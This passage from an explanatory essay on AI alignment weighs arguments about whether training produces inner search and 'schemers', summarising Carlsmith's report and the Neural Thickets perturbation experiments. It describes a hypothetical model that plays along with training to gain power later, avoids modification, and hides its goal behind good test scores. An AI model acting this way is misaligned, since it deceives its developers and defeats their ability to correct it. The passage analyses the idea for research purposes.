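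Vendrov's claim covers only methods that compare many candidates. A thermostat moves the temperature towards a target without comparing plans, and training could produce more elaborate systems that work similarly. He also expects search to appear where there are few regularities to exploit, for example when a network learns to navigate randomly generated mazes.

John Wentworth, who also writes about AI alignment, replied that general-purpose heuristics and the recursive structure of search make inner search more likely. A commenter on Vendrov's post similarly argued that a general search need not list every possible plan. People solve hard problems mostly by breaking them into subproblems and drawing analogies. Vendrov probably wouldn't call this search, so part of the dispute is about what counts as search. But a network could use such a method to plan for many different objectives, which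 is what the original argument is about.

Another commenter defends the compression argument with a version of the volume hypothesis, arguing that simple behaviours occupy more of the space of parameter settings, so gradient descent is more likely to end up with one. Vendrov replies with the example of a model that is a single square matrix of parameters. Some matrices have short descriptions, but a random matrix almost certainly does not, so the preference for simplicity is negligible in that model. Whether simple solutions take up more space depends on the architecture, as the earlier experiments with random weights found.

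A partial search could lower the loss. In chess, looking one move ahead prevents some mistakes, and looking two moves ahead prevents more. Learning to look one move ahead is harder than extending the search to two, because the network has to predict the consequences of a move, evaluate them and use the result to choose. If each part were useless alone, training would face a plateau like the one for a product of three weights. But predicting and evaluating positions can be useful for other reasons, and if training has already produced both, only the connection between them is missing, as in the copying experiments where most of the circuit was supplied ready-made.

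Written reasoning also weakens the argument from a fixed budget, because a language model gets more computation with every token it writes. Prakash and Buvanesh's model, described in the previous section, learned a general search only when simpler methods failed on its easier training graphs. But it searched in its written answers, so the result does not show that a single pass through its layers would contain a general search.

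### Many goals that lead to the same behaviour

A network could also perform well in training because this helps it reach some later goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls a model a "schemer" if it understands its training process and tries to get a high reward to gain power later. For example, a model with the goal of maximizing gold coins over all time might behave as its developers wish until they can no longer modify it.

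The argument for expecting schemers starts from the claim that many different goals would motivate scheming. If performing well in training is a useful way to gain power, then models with very different long-term goals would all perform well. The goals that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific. Many of the possible models that get a high reward would therefore be schemers, and training might select one of them.

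The number of possible goals does not by itself determine which one training selects. In modular addition, nearly all the ways to fit the training pairs give wrong answers on the unseen pairs, but networks trained with weight decay learned the correct one. Carlsmith likewise warns that counting arguments can leave out the power of selection during training.

A related argument is that training favours simple goals, and that more simple goals would produce a schemer than a non-schemer. In the *Simplicity arguments* section of the same report, Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of simplicity: the length of the program needed to reproduce what the network does, and the number of parameters the network uses to do it. He finds it more plausible that the second influences training, because a network can use the parameters it saves to improve its performance elsewhere.

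But the savings look tiny. Carlsmith considers a model with a trillion parameters that devotes at most 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then uses at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model.

Even this overstates the difference, because a schemer also needs to understand what its developers want. The comparison should count only the extra parameters needed to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. If the model can choose among 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient code needs about 50 bits to point to one. At one parameter per bit, a schemer's simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion. Carlsmith offers this as a rough guide, since nobody knows how a network would store such a goal.

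Scheming also takes computation away from the task, because the model has to reason about how its present behaviour affects its later plans and look for chances to act on them. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. A model whose goal is what its developers intended, or simply the reward, can behave equally well without this reasoning. So a schemer may even get a slightly lower reward than such a model.

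He nevertheless put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its situation, and was trained on varied, long tasks with the standard methods of 2023.

### Reaching a schemer by small steps

Gradient descent makes small changes to the current weights that improve performance, so it cannot compare a finished schemer with other finished models. Suppose a model's goal is to satisfy its curiosity during the present task. If a small change makes it care about a slightly longer period, it still has little reason to play along with training, because it does not expect to escape modification within that period. So the change may not raise the reward, even if caring about a much longer period would.

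Carlsmith gives the analogy of a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family. No tiny change to his brain would turn him into someone who plans for the distant future. Similarly, a model may need new machinery to pursue a new goal, unless its goal is stored separately from its ability to plan.

Carlsmith considers this objection fairly strong but not decisive. People once found it equally hard to believe that eyes could evolve by small steps. In a space with very many dimensions, there may be gradual routes that nobody has thought of.

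Scheming could also arise without any early reward for it. A model might acquire a long-term goal by accident, because during training the goal leads to the same behaviour as a short-term one. When the model later understands how training works, it may realise that good performance serves this goal. Developers could try to prevent this by training the model on tasks where the long-term goal lowers the reward. But they would have to start before the model understands how training works, and they might not think of every goal that could cause trouble.

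A mixed route is also possible, in which one of a model's many drives leads to a little scheming and training then gradually gives that drive more influence if this improves performance.

Scheming requires a long-term goal, knowledge of the training process and the ability to plan. Like the weights in the opening section's product, none of these has the effect without the others. But knowledge and planning also help with ordinary tasks, so training may develop both anyway. Gradient descent would then only have to find the goal, and the search could be much shorter than it looks from random starting weights.

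Once a network has the knowledge and the ability to plan, training could use the same shortcut to make it pursue the intended goal or the reward itself. Anyone who predicts scheming therefore has to explain why training would reach a schemer first, or why a schemer would remain when models with other goals do equally well.

### Whether good settings are plentiful

Some people in these debates think that good parameter settings are common and that training can move smoothly between them. If so, few useful traits would be hard to reach. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) reports evidence for the narrower claim that settings which improve performance on particular tasks are common near the weights of large pretrained models.

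Researchers added small random changes to all the weights of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often accuracy improved by a given amount. This happened more often in larger models. Most changes did not make the model better at everything. When the researchers tried 500 random changes on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and story writing, a change that helped with one task often hurt performance on others.

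To see whether such changes are common enough to be useful, Gan and Isola built a training method based on random guessing. In one experiment, they tried 5,000 changes, kept the best ones and combined the resulting models' answers by vote. Across models with up to 8 billion parameters, combining the best 50 mostly matched or beat standard methods, including reinforcement learning, with the same amount of training computation. The chance that 5,000 guesses include at least one good enough change is 99.3% if one change in 1,000 is good enough, but 0.5% if only one in a million is.

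Gan and Isola's result is compatible with Scherlis and Belrose's estimate that a random draw would almost never reach the region around a trained network. Scherlis and Belrose drew all the weights from the initialization distribution, while Gan and Isola started from weights that training had already found. A setting can be extremely rare among all possible settings and still have many good settings nearby.

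A small experiment supports this explanation. Gan and Isola made 1,000 random changes to the weights of a network that predicts how curves continue. When the network was untrained, the changes had almost no effect, and none brought it close to predicting a straight line. When it had been trained on several kinds of curve, the changes produced varied predictions, and some fitted the line well. When it had been trained on straight lines alone, it was already nearly perfect, so the changes could not improve it.

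The results do not extend to every ability. Part of the improvement came from better-formatted answers, and the tests covered skills the models mostly had already. The experiments do not show whether a small change can produce an inner search or a new long-term goal.

For scheming, plentiful neighbours would weaken the objection about small steps but also make rival goals easier to reach. Gan and Isola's method could not settle whether schemers or models with the intended goal are more common, because it judges each change by its test scores, and a schemer would try to score just as well.
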